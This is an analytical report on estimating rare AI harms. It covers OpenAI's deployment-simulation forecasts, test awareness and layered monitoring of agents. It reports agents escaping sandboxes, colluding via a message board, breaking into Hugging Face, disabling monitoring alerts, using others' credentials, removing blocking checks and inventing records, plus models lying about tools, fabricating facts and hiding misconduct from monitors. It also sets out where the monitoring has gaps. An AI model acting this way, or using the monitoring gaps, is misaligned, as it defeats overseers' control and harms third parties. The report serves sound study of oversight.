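Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, a site for sharing images. It estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection, p, is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, plus a small constant. The estimate is then

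**prevalence = Σ (views × bad / p) ÷ Σ (views / p)**

where both sums run over the sampled items, and "bad" is 1 for an item that breaks the policy and 0 for any other. The small constant gives every item some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for an item that could never be picked.

Over a year of daily use, the risk scores raised the share of bad items in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas. Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made bad items a fifth of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

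This design also protects the estimate against changes in the detector, which would distort a simple count of flags. At Pinterest the detector only affects which items get checked, and the weights correct for that. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in the detector's quality, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, although its confidence interval widened by 63%. They also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so complaints would have been a poor measure of what users saw.

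### When the grader is wrong

Weighting cannot correct a wrong label. Pinterest uses language models to label items, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. As with the fraud detector, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate when bad items are rare.

A company that knows both error rates can remove this bias with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula that recovers the true fraud rate from the flagged share. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but it applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or once the labeller's bias is nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect.

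Measuring such a small false-alarm rate requires checking many harmless items. If the measured prevalence is 0.35%, the threshold is 0.035%, and a labeller at that threshold wrongly flags only three or four of every 10,000 harmless items. Dobi and colleagues therefore use most of their validation budget on harmless items. They select those items with the same weighted sampling scheme as the main sample, because the labeller may make more mistakes on content that is popular or close to the policy line.

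Changing the labeller can create a false trend. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the bad content than a single trained human reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points less. Ignoring false alarms, if the reviewer caught 80%, switching from Gemini to Claude would lower the measured prevalence by about a fifth, even if users saw the same content.

Pinterest uses a fixed version of the labelling model where the provider allows it, and tests every update on a *gold set*, items that policy experts have labelled. It also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When prevalence jumps, staff first run the labeller again on the same items and pass the most influential ones to experts. If the labeller was at fault, they recalculate prevalence for the affected days.

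These checks matter more than a larger sample. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes in the estimates come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and shifts in the topics people post about. Outsiders can rerun the simulations but can't check the system's real accuracy, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures and model quality confidential.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

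Pinterest's method measures what has already happened. An AI developer also wants to know how a new model will behave before the public gets it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses old logs to find out:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
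2. Discard the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader count the known kinds. Their share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

For example, someone may have asked GPT-5.2 to look up a museum's opening hours. GPT-5.4 receives the same request, and the grader checks whether GPT-5.4 claims to have visited a web page it never opened. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the results need no weighting. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation because longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

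Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the "Thinking" versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tool use, and claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

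The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, companies that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the coding product Codex, OpenAI's own employees, Temporary Chats, and every conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues accept that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

Some of these gaps probably affect the rates. A user who attaches a 90-page contract gives the model an opportunity to claim it read every page. People may also choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive.

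OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the method produced many of the findings that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than its predecessor did, though OpenAI described the absolute rates as low.

### Recognising a test

One reason to estimate misbehaviour from usage logs is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer in tests than it is.

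Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues its intended goals. Third, they looked for *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work.

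| | Purpose-built tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classed as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The simulated conversations resembled real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the detector classed 5.1% of them as tests and that all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. The detector misclassified real conversations as tests mostly because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help.

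The top row of the table shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. Some tests were easy to spot because they used exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py", and a model may recognise a maths exam without answering any differently. The metagaming results are more worrying, because between 62% and 76% of transcripts from the alignment tests contained metagaming, and a monitor judged more often in those tests than in the simulated conversations that it had influenced the model's decisions.

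The problem has since grown. Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning showed much more awareness of being tested than Sol's did. It also reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, thought this weakened its tests. Real conversations therefore have a clear advantage over purpose-built tests for estimating how a model will ordinarily behave.

### How good the forecasts were

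For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates. This is a selection, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
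| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a behaviour's true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

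The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast better than repeating the last known rate, which is the AI equivalent of the recency heuristic in flu forecasting. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of cases they later observed. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). This score gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation's largest gain, on lying about tools, almost exactly cancelled its largest loss, on fabricated facts.

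The simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. Eleven behaviours changed by at least 1.5-fold between the two models, and for eight of them the simulation was closer than the old rate to the new model's rate. But selecting only these behaviours puts the old rate at a disadvantage, because using it as a forecast means predicting no change, which is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold here. Even if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would be closer for at least eight of the eleven about 11% of the time. A developer also cannot know before a release which behaviours will change this much.

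The evidence is better for the comparison with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. In 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the tests in 7. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any test, so the results gave no basis for predicting a direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the tests in 16.

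The simulation predicted the size of the rates more accurately than the tests did for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the calculations for the tests after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. That mistake had made the simulation look better against the old rate. They also updated the forecasts once after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone on the team had seen its results.

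The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

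Calculator hacking is also their best example of the simulation's other use, finding new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, before anyone was tracking it, and their automated audit later found it in a simulated release of that model. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit.

### Changed traffic or imperfect simulation

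A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations, in the simulated environment. This replay has the right traffic, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulation (apart from chance). The errors multiply:

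**forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay) × (replay ÷ real rate)**

Suppose the forecast for some behaviour is 10 per 100,000, the replay gives 12, and the real rate is 30. Changed traffic then accounts for a 1.2-fold error and the simulation for a 2.5-fold error. Together they make the forecast a third of the real rate. If the real rate were 10, the two errors would cancel, and the forecast would be right by luck.

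For the behaviours with the largest errors, most of the error came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate the replies and the software used by the live service.

Tools are harder to simulate because their output depends on the state of the world when they are called. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt models to consider whether they are being tested. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour too. A simulation in which every tool works perfectly may therefore underestimate how often a model misbehaves.

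Coding agents depend on tools most of all, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, so a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees used another language model to simulate the tools. The simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

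A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. This is promising, but GPT-5.4 was the judge, the tool simulator and the source of the real continuations, so it may overlook flaws that another model would detect.

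The error from changed traffic may not stay small either. The models in the study were all closely related, and people used them in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For instance, if ChatGPT gained a feature for making payments, users would send requests unlike any in earlier conversations.

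Traffic also changes while a model is in service. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, but for the behaviours that varied most, the change of model made the bigger difference. OpenAI updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so not all the weekly variation came from users.

The rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March 2026 and might have been very different in May. When two models were in service at different times, a comparison of their rates partly reflects differences between those periods. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from long periods, and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Flu forecasters also have to decide how much history to use.

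### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot run this study because they do not have the logs. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat, a collection of 1 million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three models answer messages from 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the real rates.

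The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old and came from people who had chosen to make them public, but it is too imprecise to detect a 50% rise in a behaviour.

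In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. The first study, which covered three of the five models, found an average error of only 2.5-fold across all misalignment behaviours, so the size of the gap between the two groups of behaviours probably depends on the models and on how the error is calculated.

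WildChat clearly differs from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, which gives a model little opportunity to misrepresent its work.

External auditors also usually lack a model's full written reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the first study, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The error grew much more for some behaviours than for others. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because the grader could no longer see whether the model had doubts it kept from the user.

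WildChat is useful mainly because anyone can put the same questions to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Their ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The agreement may mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency to behave badly, but Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that common faults, such as made-up facts, may largely determine both rankings.

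They also concede that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with another judge and got nearly the same order, but the second judge, o3, is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

### OpenAI's graders and OpenAI's models

The same objection applies to the main study. OpenAI built the models, ran the simulation, wrote the grading instructions and used its own GPT-5 Thinking to grade both the forecasts and the observed rates. Any misbehaviour the grader fails to recognise is therefore left out of both. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, a forecast of 322 per 100,000 would appear exactly right when the true rate was 644.

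The study tests whether the simulation can predict what the grader will report, which is a weaker test than checking its predictions against actual misbehaviour. Flu Trends had a similar weakness because Google judged it against doctor visits rather than infections. But the CDC collected the doctor-visit figures independently of Google, while nobody outside OpenAI measured the rates in this study.

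Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, and they warn that the graders may be imperfect. They published the graders' raw results, without a correction like Pinterest's for labelling errors. The lack of correction matters most for the rarest behaviours. The measured rate of extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000, so if a grader wrongly flagged 1 in every 50,000 harmless responses, those errors would make up nearly half of that rate.

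Some definitions also depend on the model's written reasoning. The grader counts a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to fabricate less, even if it misled users just as often. OpenAI added a related warning about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

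OpenAI deserves credit for registering its forecasts publicly and for reporting that its main hypothesis failed. Outside auditors could check the rest by having people regrade a sample of the responses, mostly ones the grader had flagged but also some it had passed, and weighting the results to correct for each response's chance of selection. Because the behaviours are so rare, the auditors would need to include many responses that the grader had passed.

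## Detecting single rare incidents caused by AI agents

A developer can estimate how often a chatbot invents facts even if the grader misses half the cases, as long as the developer knows roughly what share it misses. But a monitor meant to stop an agent from breaking into another company's servers has to catch that particular agent before it gets in.

Flu was easier to monitor than severe incidents caused by AI agents. It returns every winter, so Google could fit its model to past seasons and check it against the next one. If an estimate was too high one week and too low the next, the average for the month was still about right. Severe agent incidents follow no season, and developers have few past cases to learn from. The next one may also look quite different. If a monitor catches 99 break-ins by agents and misses one, its good average doesn't reduce the harm to the company affected by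 the one it missed.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million runs, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. One run in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Passed | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

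Only 95 of about 10,095 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general,

**share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × harmful share) / (sensitivity × harmful share + false-alarm rate × harmless share)**

A monitor with perfect sensitivity would catch the other five harmful runs but would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

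The monitor could still be worth having. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, staff would spend about 27 hours for every harmful run they caught, which is a small effort if the alternative is a break-in at another company. The greater danger is that staff will dismiss an alarm too quickly after seeing a hundred false ones in a row, or that the company will turn the alerts off at night.

The figures also depend on how much of a run the monitor checks at once. A monitor that checks each step separately, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per step, has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 200 steps. In ten million such runs, about 1.8 million would trigger false alarms.

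Judging steps separately can also miss real harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. In one of its examples, each step could look acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of *trajectories*, the full records of what an agent did in a run.

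### When nobody has seen a case

A developer that has found no harmful runs still cannot conclude that the risk is zero. If each run has a chance p of being harmful, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that still fits the evidence at 95% confidence:

**p ≈ 3/n**

After 1 million runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3 per million, and the next 10 million runs could contain 30 failures.

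A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1 million runs, and a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million. With a monitor that catches every failure, a developer would need about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a monitor that catches only half of all failures finds none in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6/n, twice the bound for a monitor that catches them all.

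OpenAI's first results from monitoring its internal coding agents are a real example. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, the system had analysed tens of millions of trajectories in the five months to March 2026 without an alert at the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. If the system analysed 20 million trajectories, the upper bound on the rate of the most severe events is about 1 in 6.7 million trajectories, assuming the monitor would have detected every such event.

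That bound applies only to internal coding work. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. Millions of uneventful coding sessions provided little evidence about how agents would behave when assigned to find and exploit software weaknesses.

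The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. In the July incident, agents working on separate tasks shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, so one agent's success made others more likely to succeed. A thousand runs provide less evidence of safety if the agents can learn from one another.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October 2026, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system uses cheap checks on a large amount of activity and expensive ones on the cases that look suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* sets out the layers:

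1. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flag patterns that may indicate misbehaviour. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts more false alarms in return.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs each case that the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's earlier work and run code in an isolated environment. A security version looks for incidents that need someone to intervene, and an alignment version looks for behaviour worth studying.
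4. For sensitive work, such as training and evaluations, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

The imaginary 10 million runs show why a developer would build layers. Suppose a reviewer forwards 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. If an investigator then forwards 95% of the remaining real alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 10 false ones reach staff, who have 96 cases to check instead of 10,095. However, the added layers increase the number of harmful runs missed from 5 to about 14.

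This calculation assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes. But a transcript that misleads the reviewer may also mislead the investigator, since both are language models reading much the same text. Network logs are useful because they come from outside the conversation, so they show a connection to another company's server even if the agent describes it as routine.

Activity from training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, its coding product, goes straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, so an incident that began at a random moment would wait up to 15 minutes on average. Its earlier system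 was slower because it reviewed sessions only after they ended, as Tarre (2026) reported in March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

### The random 5%

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Reviewing the random share gives an estimate of how many harmful runs the probes miss. Suppose the probes clear 10 million runs in a month, and the reviewer finds 10 harmful ones among the 500,000 it receives at random. Because the reviewer sees one in 20 cleared runs, the probes missed about 200 harmful runs, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 370. If the probes had correctly flagged another 800, their sensitivity would be about 80%.

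The random share does very little to help catch a particular agent. A harmful run that the probes clear has a 5% chance of being selected. If the probes miss three such runs in a month, there is an 86% chance that the sample contains none of them. Even if they miss 58, that chance is still about 5%. If the probes catch 80% of harmful runs, the random share raises the proportion reaching the reviewer to 81%.

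It also cannot reveal what the reviewer fails to recognise. To estimate how much the reviewer misses, OpenAI would need people, or a better investigator, to examine a random sample of what it clears. The company lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system, and these audits could provide that estimate if OpenAI selects the cases at random and includes ones that no monitor flagged.

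### From alert to intervention

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit, and some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. But this applies only where OpenAI has turned on paging, which sends urgent alerts to staff. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from keeping paging on around the clock for everything. Paging runs at all hours only for training of the most advanced models. It runs during office hours for other work and is off for internal Codex traffic.

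Office hours of nine to five, Monday to Friday, would cover 24% of the week, and an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours before anyone read it. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the flagged activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate work instead of waking staff.

OpenAI has widened its monitoring considerably since July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the system covered all internal deployments in which the most advanced models use tools. The company treats monitoring as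 one of several safeguards, including training models to behave well and isolating them from the internet.

A monitoring system may not review all the traffic it is meant to cover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks from 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If 10% was unreviewed and harmful runs were as common there as elsewhere, a monitor that detects 95% of the harmful runs it reviews would have caught 85.5% of all harmful runs. The share caught would be smaller if agents were more likely to misbehave in the unreviewed traffic.

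METR and Redwood tested the version in use until 21 July, so their results do not show how well the expanded system works. They described the exercise as a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from their summary. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

The version for outside customers does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause some conversations and ask the user to review them, and business customers can route alerts to their own security teams. Privacy agreements may limit how much of the conversation the monitor can read. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed instructions.

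### Detection times in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account of the July intrusion and the months before it. Together with the later reports, it allows a comparison of detection times:

| Event | Began | Someone noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' first message board at OpenAI | 12 May | Late May | About two weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July, at OpenAI | 8 days |
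| Unauthorised internet access in training | September | September | 15 minutes |
| Replay of the July incident | – | – | About 30 minutes |

In May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the managers who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Their team repaired the affected system, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. An earlier alarm would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood it and could stop the evaluations.

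The alert on 19 July came from ordinary cybersecurity monitoring, which picked up unusual activity involving credentials on OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI's investigators connected it to the alert.

The September case went much better. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen their isolation, according to The Tribune.

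This is the best evidence that the monitoring works, because the incident was real and nobody had prepared the system for it. But it is one case, from the kind of work for which paging operates at all hours. The table also includes only incidents that someone eventually detected, so the typical delay could be much longer than these cases suggest.

### Replaying a known incident

To test the expanded system, OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their *sandbox*, the isolated computer environment in which they worked. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. The Tribune reports that OpenAI believes its staff could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services".

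A replay is a useful engineering test because it can show whether the logs reach the monitors, whether the monitors recognise this behaviour, and how long they take to do so. OpenAI can repeat it after each update to check that the new version can still detect an old problem.

The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved in July. If the system tested in the replay included those improvements, the test resembles checking Google's rebuilt flu model against the same pandemic weeks Google had used to fit it.

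Even if the replay had been a fair draw from all future incidents, a single success would prove little. If a monitor catches all of k incidents, the lowest sensitivity consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

**lowest sensitivity = 0.05^(1/k)**

If a monitor is tested on one incident and detects it, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is only 5%. If it detects ten out of ten, the bound is 74%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, a developer would need the monitor to detect 59 different incidents without a miss. Running the same incident 59 times would not help.

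The replay also cannot show how many false alarms the same settings would raise. A monitor that flagged every agent would have caught the July incident immediately, so outsiders cannot judge the 30-minute figure unless OpenAI also publishes the alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

Agents in a recording also cannot react to what responders do. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the system that the agents had misused, agents found another way to reach the internet. An alert 30 hours ahead would have given staff more time, but they would still have had to stop every agent involved and keep them from finding a new route. If the alert had come after hours on a Friday, all of that time could have passed before anyone responded under the current paging rules for evaluations.

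The starting point of the replay also matters. In OpenAI's August timeline, the agents regained internet access on 8 July and first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, at least two days later. The lead of "more than 30 hours" may therefore be measured from a later escape, and the delay would be longer if measured from the first one.

The misalignment monitors were off in July, so the replay compares the new system with no misalignment monitoring. Running the old monitors on the same records would show how much of the benefit came from better monitors and how much from having monitors on at all. Independent researchers could also withhold some incidents until OpenAI had finalised its settings. Diario TI reports that no independent check of the replay had appeared as of the October post.

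OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. In these tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The company did not publish the detection rates, so readers cannot compare them with the 95% in the imaginary example.

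### Agents that interfere with monitors

A monitor may be silent because nothing has happened or because it is not running. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had found agents that weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. The company said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

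OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a case that may have been a misunderstanding, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security notifications. Deliberately suppressing the notifications would have had the same effect on monitoring. A developer could guard against such failures by sending harmless test events through the monitoring system at random times and treating any missing alert as an incident.

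During training, a model that loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may also learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, which would make the reasoning a worse proxy for what it is doing. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen this happen. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags an attempt during training, and keeps the attempt in the training data. The monitors run *asynchronously*, so the agent carries on while they work. Training doesn't have to wait for each investigation, but a fast agent may finish a harmful action before anyone can stop it.

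This policy removes one direct incentive to hide misconduct, but it may reward the misconduct itself. According to OpenAI's August account, training had reinforced complex cheating in a run that contributed to the July model, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the evaluations. The company still has to find and fix the tasks in which cheating is rewarded.

### Published cases and their frequency

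OpenAI publishes cases such as the disabled alerts under its misalignment reporting framework. It says it does this to make new forms of misalignment public and let others examine the evidence and the company's interpretation. The reports are therefore closer to medical case studies than to a disease register. When Ghaffary's article appeared, OpenAI was still assessing whether the two coding cases reflected a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

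OpenAI's explanation of its monitoring data shows why such cases should not be used to estimate how often failures occur. The cases found depend on the work the models do and the failures the monitors can detect. Users and tasks change between models, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent observers from seeing what the model would have done next. The company adds that its own researchers use models in particular ways, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

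A rise in published cases could come from more agent runs, better monitors or a decision to publish more. A company that mainly publishes new kinds of failure might report the first case of a problem but not later ones.

Because some severe failures may never appear in routine traffic, OpenAI also has auditor agents search for them. These agents change a task or its environment, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible and test whether the monitors catch it, but it can't measure how often the failure occurs in normal use, because the auditors chose the conditions to provoke it.

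### Logs and evidence

OpenAI could replay the July incident only because it had kept detailed records of what the agents did. Many organisations that use agents may have no comparable records. On 14 May, NIST held a workshop on handling AI incidents, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site covering US government contracting, the workshop's November report found that conventional monitoring of networks, computers and user accounts may miss unauthorised actions by agents, changes in a model's behaviour, and malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads.

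Participants therefore wanted records from what the report calls the reasoning layer, showing how an agent arrived at its actions. Without these records, investigators, like readers of news stories, cannot tell whether a hidden malicious instruction or a misunderstanding caused an incident.

Organisations have to set up these records before an incident. An abstract for one of the workshop talks, published by NIST (2026), lists prompt logs, baselines for detecting changes in a model, and records of access to the numerical data that AI systems use to search documents. It also recommends an inventory of models, training data and the tools that agents can access. Without a baseline, investigators cannot tell whether the behaviour they find is new.

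Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a log because the same model can respond differently to the same request. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at a task, 100 reruns have only about a 10% chance of reproducing it. When the reruns don't reproduce the failure, investigators might wrongly conclude that the incident had some other cause.

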